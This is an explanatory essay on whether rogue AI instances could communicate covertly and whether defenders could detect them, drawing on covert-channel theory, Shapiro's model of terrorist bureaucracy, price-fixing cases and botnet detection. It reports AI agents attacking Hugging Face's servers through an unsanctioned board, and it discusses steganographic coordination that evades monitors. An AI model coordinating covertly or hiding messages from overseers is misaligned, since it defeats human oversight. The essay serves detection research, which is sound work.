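# Covert communication between AI instances, and whether defenders can detect it

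## The question: can many AI copies act as one without being noticed?

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, called instances. Each instance has its own task and its own context, which is the text, files and results it is working with, and by default it has no information about what the other instances are doing. Communication between instances becomes a safety problem when some of them go rogue, meaning they act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Rogue instances could do more together than separately, but they would have to exchange messages to work together, and a defender might notice. A defender is anyone trying to find or stop them, such as the developer, a cloud provider, a network operator, a victim or a government.

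Suppose 300 copies of one model are running on separate machines and working to a common plan. One of them, copy 212, finds that a password the plan depends on has stopped working. The other 299 have the same weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), but weights don't change when a copy reads an error message, so only copy 212 has this information, in its context. Unless it tells the others, they will carry on with a plan that can no longer work, and a few may trigger an alarm by repeatedly trying the old password.

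Copies also have to share useful discoveries in the same way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 involving OpenAI's agents, which are instances that can run commands and use software tools. Hundreds of them dropped their other work after a way into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, appeared on a message board that OpenAI had not permitted.

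The copies need to coordinate as well as share news. One copy has to assign work, or forty of them will try the same thing while none tries the next. If a message turns out to be wrong, its sender has to retract it before the others act on it. A "stop" message is useful only if the receiver can tell who sent it, because it might come from the copy in charge of that part of the plan, a copy that has mixed up its names, or a defender who has found the channel and is writing to it.

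The copies' messages have to pass through some system. If copy 212 writes to each of the others directly, that makes 299 messages, or 598 if every copy sends back an acknowledgement. If it leaves a single note in a shared folder, there is one write followed by 299 reads, by machines that may have no other reason to open the file. The shared folder concentrates the evidence in one place instead of spreading it across hundreds of messages. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) points out that a request to a web server may follow a query to the Domain Name System, which turns the names of websites into numeric addresses, and that relays and caches may sit in between. Each of these systems can observe something about the exchange.

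A trace leads to discovery, though, only if somebody keeps the record, looks at it and recognises what it shows. The computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) noted in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* that users can point to the wrong answers a faulty program gives them, but will generally see no sign that a program has leaked their confidential data.

### Hidden, encrypted and merely unsanctioned

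The term "covert channel" also comes from Lampson's note. He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure it would not pass the data back to the program's owner. In some of the leaks he listed, the program simply wrote the data somewhere, such as a file that its owner could read later. Less obviously, it could encode information in the bill it sent, or vary the load on the computer so that another program could read the information from changes in performance. Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths like system load, which are "not intended for information transfer at all".

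Later usage is wider. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines a covert channel as an unintended or unauthorised channel through which two cooperating parties pass information against the system's security policy, but without exceeding their access rights. This includes storage that one party writes and the other reads, as well as signals that one party sends by slowing the system down or speeding it up. The condition about access rights explains much of the difficulty of detection, because a check of permissions finds nothing when each party does only what it is permitted to do. With AI agents, it makes sense to count messages hidden inside permitted ones as covert channels too, since agents that work together usually have some permitted way to talk.

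Hiding a message in that way is steganography, which people often confuse with encryption. Encryption conceals what a message means, but anyone watching the channel can still see that a message was sent, and may well wonder why the sender encrypted it. Steganography, in Shirey's definition, hides the existence of the message. An observer might see an ordinary remark about a delivery date, and only the recipient knows which features of the remark to read. A sender can do both by encrypting a message and then hiding the result.

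An unsanctioned channel is one that the operators did not permit, and its users may make no effort to hide it. For example, agents might leave each other notes in plain English in a scratch folder, where anyone who opens the folder can read them. Agents can also hide a message inside a conversation they are permitted to have. To catch the notes, a defender has to know where to look, whereas to catch the hidden message, they have to detect it in a conversation they are already watching and that looks normal.

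Finally, traffic analysis means learning about communicators from who contacts whom, when and how much, without reading what they write. Cooper and colleagues say it can draw on the amount, direction, timing and size of the traffic, among other things, and that it works "even if flows are encrypted". They also list the absence of traffic, so a group that suddenly goes quiet reveals information too. In the example above, a traffic analyst who could see enough of the network might notice 299 machines contacting the same server within a minute of each other, even without knowing anything about passwords.

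### Three things to detect

"Detecting covert communication" can mean finding out that a channel exists, what the messages say, or who is using it. Cooper and colleagues separate these when they list what an observer may be interested in: the content of a communication, the identities involved, and the fact that it took place. A defender can know some of these without knowing the others. With ordinary encrypted traffic, the defender knows that the channel exists and which machines are using it, but can't read the messages. With a folder of notes signed with invented names, the defender knows about the channel and can read the notes, but may not know which instances wrote them. With successful steganography, the defender may know who is talking and have the whole visible conversation on file, but not know that it contains a second, hidden conversation.

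Which of these matters most depends on the defender's goal. Closing a channel only requires finding it, though the instances using it may open another. Shutting down those instances requires identifying them, and stopping their plan probably requires reading at least some of the messages.

Identifying an individual may be harder among AI instances than among people. Cooper and colleagues define anonymity as an observer's inability to pick out one individual from a set whose members all look the same to the observer. Copies of one model form such a set, since they presumably write alike and make similar mistakes. A writing style that would identify a human author may therefore identify only the model, not the particular copy. A defender who has machine addresses and login records can still tell the copies apart.

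The text of a message is not always enough to show what the message does. "The delivery slips to Tuesday" may be a scheduling note or a signal that two agents agreed on beforehand. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) examines this problem for a monitor, meaning a person or program that inspects messages, actions or traffic for signs of forbidden coordination. A standard way to test whether a secret influences public behaviour is to compare a system's outputs under different values of the secret. This requires knowing which secret went with which output. A monitor that sees only the messages does not know this, so it can't make the comparison however many messages it collects.

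### Inside one developer's systems, and outside them

How serious this is depends heavily on where the instances are running. Defenders have a lot of evidence when the instances run inside a developer's own systems. The developer can keep transcripts of what each instance read, wrote and ran, along with the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It can examine activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. In principle, it could also rerun an instance from the same starting point with a different private fact in its context and see whether its messages change. A monitor with access only to the messages cannot make this comparison.

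Defenders can have access to all this without having read it. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. There was so much text that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Instances may also run outside the developer's systems, either because someone stole the weights or because the instances rented servers or broke into them. A cloud provider can then see which customer rents which machine and how much data goes in and out. A network operator sees addresses and timing for the traffic that crosses its own lines, and a victim has the logs of its own servers. The developer, who knows the model best, may see nothing. Together these parties might hold enough data to reconstruct the whole group, but each party's data looks ordinary by itself, and the parties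 may not be in the habit of sharing it or may have no legal right to.

This can happen without any theft or break-in. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of a procurement auction in which the suppliers' AI agents rig the bidding. The auction operator cannot inspect the suppliers' models, because each supplier runs its own agent and keeps the weights, activations and private instructions to itself. No agent breaks a local rule, no single transcript is incriminating, and the operator sees only well-formed bids.

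An instance inside a developer's systems may be able to post messages to an outside website, where an instance running elsewhere may read them. The developer then has a full record of the first instance's side of the conversation but no record of the second's.

### Two answers

One answer is that the copies' messages will expose them. A group needs to communicate when its plan runs into surprises, and the more closely it steers its members, the more messages it sends. Traffic analysis generally improves as the number of observed messages grows. The group can send fewer messages, but then its members act on outdated instructions and get in each other's way. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro has described this choice in clandestine human organisations as a tradeoff between security and control, and on this view AI copies face it too. The argument assumes that a defender can see the traffic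 and distinguish it from everything else on the network. That may be reasonable inside one company, but on the open internet, short messages between 300 machines are a very small part of the traffic.

The other answer is that AI copies escape the tradeoff. There are three separate reasons for thinking so, and people can easily switch between them without noticing. Evidence for one does little to support the other two.

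One is that copies share aims. Much of what a human leader sends to the members of a secret group is meant to keep them in line: orders to report back, checks on the money, threats. Copies with the same aims could drop most of that. They might also manage with shorter messages. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand notes that seemed to contain too little context to make sense, and they suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar AIs working on the same or similar tasks. But identical weights do not guarantee identical aims, since each copy has its own task and context. And a perfectly loyal copy that has not heard about the password will still follow the old plan. So even if this claim is right, copies would still need to send each other news. Judging the claim would require knowing whether copies stick to a common aim when that means giving up their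 own tasks, and how many of their messages they could then do without.

A second reason is that copies could hide their messages. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents can make their coordination indistinguishable from harmless interaction, even to an overseer who sees every message. If so, the fact that control requires communication doesn't help the defender. The paper is explicitly about future threats, which the structure of such systems makes possible but which are "not yet widely observed in practice". Lampson's older work gives the worry some support. He doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he called total isolation, the one rule he thought plainly sufficient, impractical. He did suggest that defenders could accept some leakage and limit how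 much gets through. It still has to be shown that AI instances can hide messages from a competent monitor, and that the hidden channel can carry enough information to coordinate a plan.

The last reason is that the copies might finish before anyone reacts, whether or not they are hidden. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, two days after the attack on it began, and software can do a lot in two days. If so, the defender may detect the channel, read it and identify every user, and still be too late. The relevant evidence is how long the plan takes, how long it takes for an alarm to go off, and how long after that someone with the authority to shut the copies down does so.

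It may also be hard for copies to communicate both quickly and covertly. Lampson remarked that a channel made of faint effects on a computer's performance can be made reliable, but that its data rate may be very low. Copies that communicate at such a low rate will take longer to exchange information, which gives the defender more time.

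## Covert human organisations: control costs security

The view that a covert group's messages will give it away comes largely from research on people, particularly terrorist groups. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) starts from the odd fact that such groups leave behind ordinary office paperwork. Groups as different as the Red Brigades in Italy, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida produced organisation charts, expense reports and similar records, even though their members risked prison or death if the authorities identified them.

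Shapiro argues that leaders have to delegate attacks, fundraising and recruiting to people they can't fully trust or inform, and that anything they do about this creates security risks. His later book, *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), expands the argument and traces the problem back to the 1880s.

### Why leaders and members disagree

Shapiro distinguishes people's underlying preferences, which are what they ultimately want, from their induced preferences, which are what they want to do at a given moment. Induced preferences also depend on what people have heard and how they interpret it, so two people with the same underlying preferences can want to do different things.

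Shapiro gives an example of each kind of disagreement from Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group in Indonesia. In 2004 the leader of a breakaway faction asked a commander in the group's main military wing for men, money and explosives to attack Americans and their allies. The commander refused because he had a different idea of what the group's fighters were for. In 1999 the group's leader ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to the city of Ambon. The command's members resisted for several months because they thought the violence there was a political conflict between locals and migrants, not a religious one. In this second case, he says, both sides had the same information but disagreed about what it meant.

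Leaders and cells often have different information. During the Islamist revolt in Syria around 1980, local cells repeatedly carried out attacks that leaders abroad opposed because of what those leaders knew about the wider political situation. Recruitment adds to the disagreement, because people who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Isolation does too, because cells that live underground can come to value action for its own sake.

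### The leader's choice, step by step

Shapiro models this mathematically with one leader and one operative. The possible targets are points on a line, and one of them is best for the group's political aims. The leader knows which one, but the operative knows only the range of possibilities. The leader can send a message about the best target, but a message may alert the authorities and so lowers the chance that the attack succeeds. The operative then attacks, with or without a message.

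Four numbers describe the situation:

- *l* is the probability of success when the leader is silent.
- *h* is the probability of success when the leader communicates. It is smaller than *l*. (The letters stand for low and high control.)
- *f* is the cost of a failed attack.
- *β* is the cost of missing the best target by one unit of distance.

In the simplest case, the leader and the operative have identical preferences, so the operative believes any message from the leader and follows it exactly. If the leader sends one, the attack either hits the best target, with probability *h* and no cost, or fails, with cost *f*. The expected cost is (1 − *h*)*f*.

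If the leader stays silent, the operative attacks the middle of the range by default. Let *x* be the distance between this default and the best target. The attack succeeds with probability *l*, with a loss of *βx* for being off target, and fails with probability 1 − *l*, with a loss of *f*. The expected loss is therefore *lβx* + (1 − *l*)*f*.

The leader should communicate when silence costs more, that is, when *lβx* + (1 − *l*)*f* is greater than (1 − *h*)*f*. Subtracting (1 − *l*)*f* from both sides leaves *lβx* > *f*(*l* − *h*), and dividing by *lβ* gives the rule:

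*x* > *f*(*l* − *h*) / (*βl*)

So the leader sends a message only if the best target is far enough from what the operative would have done anyway.

Suppose that *l* is 0.8, *h* is 0.6, *f* is 10 and *β* is 1, and that the best target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. The operative's default guess is 10, and the threshold is 10 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 2.5. If the best target is at 11, the leader's loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 if he stays silent and 0.4 × 10 = 4 if he sends a message, so he stays silent and accepts a small miss. If the best target is at 18, the loss from silence is 8.4 and the loss from a message is still 4, so he sends one. He stays silent 25% of the time, when the best target is between 7.5 and 12.5.

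Better surveillance might reduce *h* to 0.4. The threshold then doubles to 5, and the leader is silent 50% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the overall chance of success and the average miss:

| Success when communicating (*h*) | Threshold | Leader silent | Attacks that succeed | Average distance from best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (messages carry no risk) | 0 | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 25% | 65% | 0.3 |
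| 0.4 | 5 | 50% | 60% | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 75% | 65% | 2.8 |

The fourth column falls and then rises. As messages become more dangerous to send, the leader sends fewer of them, and beyond some point this saves more attacks than the surveillance stops. The group's attacks also become less accurate, because more of them rest on a guess. Better surveillance of messages therefore does not necessarily help a defender who wants to stop attacks rather than make them badly aimed.

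The penalty for failure matters just as much. If *f* were 40 instead of 10, with *h* back at 0.6, the threshold would be 10. No target in the range is more than 10 away from the default guess, so the leader would never send a message.

### Same aims, different information

In this calculation, the leader has to choose between a riskier attack and a less accurate one even though the operative wants exactly what the leader wants and follows every instruction. Shapiro likewise concludes that groups in an uncertain environment may face the tradeoff even if leaders and operatives agree perfectly about targets.

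The *risk per message* is the drop in the chance of success from *l* to *h*. The *difference in information* is how far the best action may be from what the uninformed party would do by default. *Preference divergence* is the gap between what the leader wants done and what the operative wants to do. Even when preference divergence is zero, the tradeoff disappears only if messages carry no risk, so that *h* equals *l* and the threshold is zero, or if there is nothing worth telling because the default guess is always good enough.

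For AI copies, identical preferences would remove only one of the three quantities. Copy 212 would still have to weigh the risk of telling the others that the password had failed. The calculation is the same even though the better-informed party here is an ordinary member, not the leader. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, have no aims of their own but still need orders. Copies that trust each other may have reason to send more messages, because each message is more useful to the recipient.

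In Shapiro's model, disagreement between the leader and the operative makes messages less informative and so less worth the risk. Suppose the operative would always rather attack a target some distance *d* below the one the leader prefers. If the leader names the best target honestly, the operative attacks *d* below it. The leader could correct for this by naming a target *d* higher, but the operative would come to expect the exaggeration and discount it, and the leader would have to exaggerate further, so no precise message stays believable. Vague messages can still be believed, a result Shapiro takes from a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The leader can credibly say that the best target is somewhere near the top of the range, and the closer the two sides' preferences are, the narrower the ranges he can credibly name.

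This may seem backwards, since one would expect leaders to watch unruly members more closely. A two-round version of the model partly fits that expectation. In it, the leader can punish an operative who attacks the wrong target and replace him with a better operative. If the threat is believable and serious enough, a disloyal operative behaves like a loyal one in the first round, and the leader communicates with him as though they had identical preferences. But punishment is difficult in a group of armed people. David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that his commander had to worry about his own men shooting him.

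The threat of punishment can also be too easy to carry out. If the leader would replace an operative on suspicion alone, a disloyal operative gains nothing by behaving well, and communication in the model breaks down. Leaders do best when they can punish operatives but find it worthwhile only when they are sure of disloyalty.

Even this version leaves out much of the paperwork that prompted the theory. Its messages go from the leader to the operative, whereas expense reports go the other way. Shapiro answers that demanding reports also tells subordinates what their superiors care about. That is plausible, but the more obvious purpose of an expense report is to catch theft, and the equations don't include that purpose.

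### When pressure produces more messages

In the worked example, more surveillance made the leader communicate less. Shapiro also finds conditions under which harsher countermeasures lead to more communication, which can happen in two ways.

The easier one follows from the rule for identical preferences. The threshold can be rewritten as (*f*/*β*) × (1 − *h*/*l*), so the two chances of success affect it only through their ratio. Wiretaps mostly reduce *h*, the chance that an instructed attack succeeds. Guards and barriers at likely targets also reduce *l*, the chance that an uninstructed one does, and may reduce it by more. If they lowered *l* from 0.8 to 0.64 and left *h* at 0.6, silence would lose most of its advantage. The threshold would fall from 2.5 to about 0.6, and the leader would be silent only 6% of the time.

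The other way applies when preferences differ and messages are vague. Shapiro considers a leader who can only indicate the low end or the high end of the range of possible targets, or say nothing. Countermeasures that hit communicating groups harder then reduce communication if the range is narrower than 6*f*/*β*, and increase it if the range is wider. With *f* at 10 and *β* at 1, the threshold is 60, so in the example, where the range is 20, such countermeasures reduce communication. With a range of 100, by Shapiro's equations, the leader is silent 31% of the time when *h* is 0.6 and 28% when *h* is 0.4.

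This is because a vague message can still leave the operative far from the best target. If the range is wide, such a miss may be worse for the leader than a failed attack, so he minds less if the authorities stop it. This result is slightly strange, because a leader who would rather see his own attack fail could presumably call it off, but the model doesn't include that option. The result also can't arise when the leader and operative have identical preferences, because messages are then exact and the operative doesn't miss. In that case, only the change in the ratio can make pressure backfire.

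Shapiro thinks these results help explain why many groups have responded to crackdowns by centralising authority. They also suggest that defenders can target a group's need to communicate as well as the risk of each message. He recommends making operatives less certain about which attacks would serve their cause, for instance by publicising some foiled plots loudly and announcing others with a brief notice online. Leaders would then have more to explain, so they would have to communicate more. Publicising embezzlement inside a group could similarly push its leaders to keep more records, which the authorities might later capture.

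### The files from Sinjar

In October 2007 coalition forces raided a site near Sinjar, on the Syrian border, and captured a large collection of documents from al-Qaida in Iraq, which by then called itself the Islamic State of Iraq. Shapiro had developed his theory before the documents became available, and he used 109 of them to test it.

The theory predicts that leaders will exert more control when hitting the wrong target does more harm to their organisation. By many accounts, the group's relations with the people of western Iraq began to worsen in the summer of 2006, and from then on badly chosen violence and theft from locals did it more political damage. So its paperwork should have become more thorough over the following months, despite heavy military pressure.

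Shapiro found this in the documents he could put in order. A financial report for late October to late December 2006 divided spending into broad categories such as guest houses and salaries. A report for late January to early February 2007 covered only 15 days and listed every payment with its recipient and purpose. Notes on personnel were informal in October and November and typed in December, and by January the group had a standard form for foreign fighters. Other memos required two signatures for any money spent, one for receiving it and one to show what it was for.

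The leaders knew this was dangerous. One memo told local commanders to send their information to the regional administrator every week on a flash drive and to keep none of it themselves, because of the security risk.

Shapiro notes that the documents are not a random sample of the group's correspondence, and that translators used to working in bureaucracies may have added some of the managerial tone. A more basic problem is that the trend covers less than a year in one part of one organisation, which declared itself a state in October 2006. A group that wants to look like a government has other reasons to introduce forms. Shapiro thinks the records partly served to persuade locals that the group handled money properly, which has little to do with informing operatives.

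The personnel files from the same raid show more clearly how such records can damage a group's security. Felter and Fishman (2007) analysed them in *Al-Qa'ida's Foreign Fighters in Iraq*, for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point. After removing blanks and duplicates, they had 606 records of foreigners who had entered Iraq between August 2006 and August 2007. Many gave the fighter's home town, age and occupation, the name of his recruiter and the route he had taken.

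The researchers could reconstruct parts of the recruitment network from these files. Fifty-two of the fighters came from Darnah, a Libyan town of about 80,000 people, and 51 came from Riyadh, a city of more than four million. Of the Libyans who recorded their route, 84% had travelled through Egypt and then flown to Syria. Earlier studies had put the Libyan share of foreign fighters at no more than 4%, but in these files it was almost 19%.

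American officials used the files straight away. DeYoung (2008), in *Papers Paint New Portrait of Iraq's Foreign Insurgents*, reports that the military raised its estimate of the foreign share of suicide bombers from 75% to 90%, and that the State Department's counterterrorism chief brought up the documents in talks with Arab and North African governments. Many forms also listed phone numbers. Fishman and his colleagues called them, but many didn't work or went unanswered. One Tunisian who had given only an alias had also listed a number in a suburb of Stockholm. A Swedish newspaper called it and reached a man who said he was the fighter's cousin.

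Joseph Felter told CBS News, in *The Terrorists' Paper Trail In Iraq*, that simply having these records was "a big security risk". Once captured in a raid, the files exposed recruiters, routes and families in other countries, which made that one raid far more harmful. Shapiro's model includes only the reduced chance that the current attack succeeds, so it probably understates how much control through written records harms a group over time.

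Even a perfectly loyal organisation would have needed some of this paperwork, judging by forms that ask whether a recruit is a doctor, or whether he has come to fight or to die. Fishman told DeYoung that a group receiving hundreds of people with different skills and intentions has to build a bureaucracy to use them well.

Other questions only make sense if somebody might be cheating. CBS News quotes one that asked recruits how the coordinator in Syria had treated them. A Saudi who had arrived with $1,000 answered that the coordinator took all of it and gave back $200. The Combating Terrorism Center's second report on the files, *Bombers, Bank Accounts, and Bleedout* (2008), concludes that the leaders probably demanded regular accounts because of theft and crime, despite the security risk of a longer paper trail. It also describes contracts in which future suicide bombers agreed not to back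 out. A group whose leaders and members wanted the same things could drop the contracts and the audits, but it would still need the list of who had arrived and what they could do.

Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, gave CBS News a less flattering explanation. He said that keeping track of people who cross borders is partly logistics, but that forms on official letterhead also impress recruits and make the organisation look bigger than it is. If he is right, some of the risk the organisation took did not improve its control or coordination.

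The group's successor, the Islamic State, still kept personnel files after the capture. *Beyond Syria and Iraq, the Islamic State's HR Files Illuminate Dangerous Trends*, published by War on the Rocks, compares a later sample of them with other estimates from 2013 and 2014. Perhaps the group's leaders thought the files were worth the risk. By then they also controlled territory, which makes paper records easier to protect.

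### Price-fixing: who got convicted

Executives who secretly agree on prices are easier to study than terrorist groups, which are an extreme case and whose members often die before anyone can question them. *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, a 1993 study by the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner, examines a price-fixing scandal in the American heavy electrical equipment industry of the 1950s. The scandal involved 40 manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse. OpenScienceASAP's review summarises the study.

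Baker and Faulkner compared the networks of three conspiracies within the industry. Two concerned switchgear and transformers, which were fairly standard products with regular orders. The third concerned turbines, where the conspirators had to handle more information and make more complicated decisions. All three needed about the same degree of secrecy and made direct contact with competitors legally dangerous.

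According to economic theory, a legal organisation works best when decentralised if it handles a lot of complex information, and as a hierarchy if its tasks are simple. The conspiracies showed the opposite pattern. The turbine conspiracy was the most centralised, because its difficult decisions required communication through the centre. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies handled simple, regular business that needed little direction, and they had a looser, two-tier structure that put a buffer between the levels of command.

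Being central to a conspiracy most increased a participant's chance of a guilty verdict, followed by taking part in a decentralised conspiracy, being a top executive in the centralised turbine conspiracy, and being a middle manager. Participants in the turbine conspiracy were therefore safer overall, but its top executives were not.

This fits the idea that contact creates exposure, and it also suggests that leaders have to be directly involved when the work is complicated. But the study measures conviction rather than detection. Prosecutors already knew about all three conspiracies, and a person who has dealt with many others has many possible witnesses against him, so the study doesn't show that the conspirators' communication led to their discovery. It also compares only three conspiracies in one industry, so other differences between turbines and switchgear could explain part of the contrast.

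### The shape of the network

Shapiro's model has only two people, but a larger group also has to decide who communicates with whom. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, looked for the network that best balances secrecy against efficient exchange of information. They considered every network that connects a given number of people with no one cut off, and treated the choice as a bargain between the two goals.

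If every member is equally likely to be exposed, the best network is either a star, in which one central person communicates with each of the others, or a complete network, in which everyone communicates with everyone. The better choice depends on the probability that the authorities detect a given link. A group of 20 needs 19 links for a star and 190 for a complete network, so the star is presumably better when links are easy to detect.

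The star's weakness is that the person in the middle is connected to everybody. When Lindelauf and colleagues let the risk of exposure depend on a member's position, the star was no longer best. If they judged efficiency by average performance, the best structures were a ring with extra connections or a wheel, which is a ring with a hub. For worst-case performance, windmill-shaped networks, with several small clusters around a shared centre, came close to the best. The 2008 discussion paper of the same title describes the solutions as similar to networks of cells.

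Police and intelligence services often try to capture the best-connected people in a covert network. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) finds that networks balanced between secrecy and information withstand this strategy well. A defender who detects some of the links and removes the most prominent members may therefore leave a group that still works.

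These results describe ideal networks, and real ones vary more. In a magazine article on criminal and extremist networks, the sociologist Nick Crossley notes that early researchers expected the need for secrecy to produce particular structures, and that some expected a tradeoff between secrecy and efficiency. Empirical studies have instead found a range of structures, which reflect different strategies for staying secret and very different conditions. This counts against predicting a group's structure from its need for secrecy alone, but it is less of a problem for Shapiro's theory, which predicts that groups will differ depending on how uncertain, divided and closely pursued they are.

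### Can a group get more security without losing control?

The evidence in Shapiro's book extends well beyond Iraq. According to a largely favourable review by Marone (2014), Shapiro examined 108 autobiographies and memoirs by members of 40 groups, and compared rival groups in Tsarist Russia, Northern Ireland and the Palestinian territories. Comparing groups within the same conflict helps to hold government pressure constant. Memoirs are a selective source, but Shapiro argues that memoirists tend to leave out internal quarrels and dull paperwork, so if anything they understate the pattern.

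The mathematical model shows that the tradeoff between control and security can arise without any disloyalty. The case histories could hardly show this, because their groups were full of people who disagreed. Marone doubts that the model is necessary, especially for readers who don't know game theory, and he may be right for a historical account of terrorism.

Marone's more serious objection concerns the Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved its military operations to small cells, set up an internal security squad, trained its members to resist interrogation and created a separate command for the north. Shapiro acknowledges that this made the group more secure and more efficient "without a huge drop in control", which appears to contradict his theory. He argues that the reorganisation introduced new "organizational technology" and that such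 innovations seem to be relatively rare in terrorism. Marone asks what this technology is, whether it is in fact rare, and whether the tradeoff might be less rigid than Shapiro claims.

Shapiro's reply is reasonable up to a point. In the model, better methods raise *h*, the chance of success when communicating, and bring it closer to *l*. The group can then have more security and more control than before, but as long as a gap remains, each further message still makes it less secure. The IRA case is therefore compatible with a milder tradeoff. But it shows that the risk per message is not fixed for covert groups, since one group reduced it considerably in about three years. Shapiro's reply also makes his theory harder to test, because unless he can say in advance what counts as new organisational technology, he can explain away any group that becomes more secure without losing control.

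## Botnets: obedient copies found through their traffic

A botnet is a network of computers infected with the same malicious program. The copy on each computer, called a bot, waits for commands from the network's operator, the botmaster, and then sends spam, attacks websites or looks for more computers to infect. Bots have no preferences that could conflict with the botmaster's, so preference divergence in Shapiro's model is zero. The risk of each message and the difference in information between the botmaster and the bots remain.

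A botmaster has to keep sending instructions after his program spreads, because he doesn't know in advance which spam campaign somebody will pay for or which of his servers defenders will shut down. *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) describes the command channel that carries these instructions as possibly the weakest link of a botnet. A defender who finds the channel can identify the control server and the infected machines that connect to it, and interrupting the channel leaves the botmaster without control.

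### Three ways to deliver commands

The simplest arrangement is a central server. In what Gu and colleagues call the push style, bots stay connected to a chat server and receive each command as soon as the botmaster types it. In the pull style, the botmaster leaves commands in a file on a web server, which the bots read at intervals. Pulling blends in better with normal web browsing, but the botmaster has to wait for the bots to check in. In both cases, a defender can see many machines contacting one address and can disable the whole network by shutting that address down.

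A peer-to-peer botnet has no such address. Each bot keeps a list of some of the others, and commands pass from neighbour to neighbour, which takes constant upkeep. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) describes how bots in the Storm network, which spread in 2007, frequently searched their neighbours for new command files and sent extra messages to confirm that they were still connected. A defender who learns the protocol can also request one bot's list, then the lists of the bots on it, and map much of the network this way.

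The last arrangement uses scheduled meeting points. Every bot runs the same formula on the current date to produce a list of website names, then tries to contact them. The botmaster also runs the formula and registers one of the names. Defenders can't seize the meeting point in advance, because it doesn't exist until the botmaster registers it, but anyone who extracts the formula from a captured bot can compute the same list.

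Scheduled meeting points also produce many failed lookups. Most of the names on the list are unregistered, so the Domain Name System returns an error when a bot looks them up. Typing mistakes cause the same error, but they are very unlikely to make fifty office computers look up the same thirty nonexistent names on the same morning. Peer-to-peer bots can produce similar failures. The BotMiner paper describes running a bot called Nugache on a test machine, where it repeatedly tried to reach its starting peers, many of which were no longer available.

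### Grouping machines that act together

A single bot's command traffic is small and looks like ordinary web or chat traffic, so BotSniffer, a detection program that Gu, Zhang and Lee built, looks at groups of machines. It monitors the traffic between an organisation's network and the outside world, and groups together all the machines that contact the same outside server. For each period of, say, five minutes, it checks whether more than about half of a group did something a bot might do on command, such as sending spam or scanning for other computers to attack. If so, the period counts as a match.

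One match could be a coincidence, so BotSniffer accumulates evidence with a standard statistical procedure, the sequential probability ratio test. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let *p* be the chance of a match if the group is a botnet, and *q* the chance if it is innocent. Each match multiplies the score by *p*/*q*, and each period without one multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). (The program adds logarithms instead, which is equivalent.) The operator chooses tolerable rates of false positives, *a*, and missed botnets, *b*. The program raises an alarm when the score reaches (1 − *b*)/*a* and clears the group when it falls to *b*/(1 − *a*).

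Gu and colleagues set *a* to 0.005 and *b* to 0.01, which puts the alarm at 198 and the all-clear at about 0.01. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.15, a match multiplies the score by about 4.7, and a period without a match divides it by about 2.8. Four matches in a row bring the score to 474 and trigger the alarm, while five periods in a row without a match clear the group.

Larger groups are easier to catch. BotSniffer can also compare the text of the messages that machines send, and four machines make six pairs to compare. If the chance that any one pair sends similar messages is 0.7 in a botnet and 0.15 in an innocent group, at least half of the pairs will match about 93% of the time in a botnet and 5% of the time in an innocent group. Two such results are then enough for an alarm. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, which isn't quite right for people in a chat room, since they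 react to each other. In one case several users sent long rows of "@" signs at about the same time, and BotSniffer flagged their server.

That was one of 11 false alarms among 6,848 servers in about 189 days of recorded chat traffic from a university campus, a rate of 0.16%. All 11 came from a mode that judges a channel by the messages arriving at a single machine. Comparing several machines inside the network produced no false alarms, including on five shorter recordings of all campus traffic. The program also found all eight botnets the researchers gave it, but five of these ran in the researchers' own virtual networks, and the researchers had written two of those five.

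One of those two waited a random time between visits to its server. A method that looked for regular visits by a single machine missed it, but the group comparison still worked because the bots acted together after receiving their orders.

BotMiner does not assume that the bots share a server. It keeps one record of which machines communicate with each other and a separate record of which ones show suspicious activity. It uses the first record to group machines with similar traffic, measured by connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It uses the second to group machines that scan, send spam or download programs in similar ways. It then checks how much the traffic groups overlap with the activity groups.

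Suppose that ten machines scan the internet in the same way, twelve have similar traffic, and eight belong to both groups. There are 14 machines in total, so the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57, which is added to the suspicion score of each of the eight. Machines running the same file-sharing program also have similar traffic, but they don't usually start scanning for victims together.

Gu and colleagues ran BotMiner on ten days of campus traffic from late 2007, with recordings of eight botnets, two of them peer-to-peer, mixed into one day. BotMiner detected all eight botnets and identified 372 of the 374 bots. On the ordinary traffic, it wrongly flagged between zero and 1% of the machines active each day, often because people had downloaded software from the same less popular website.

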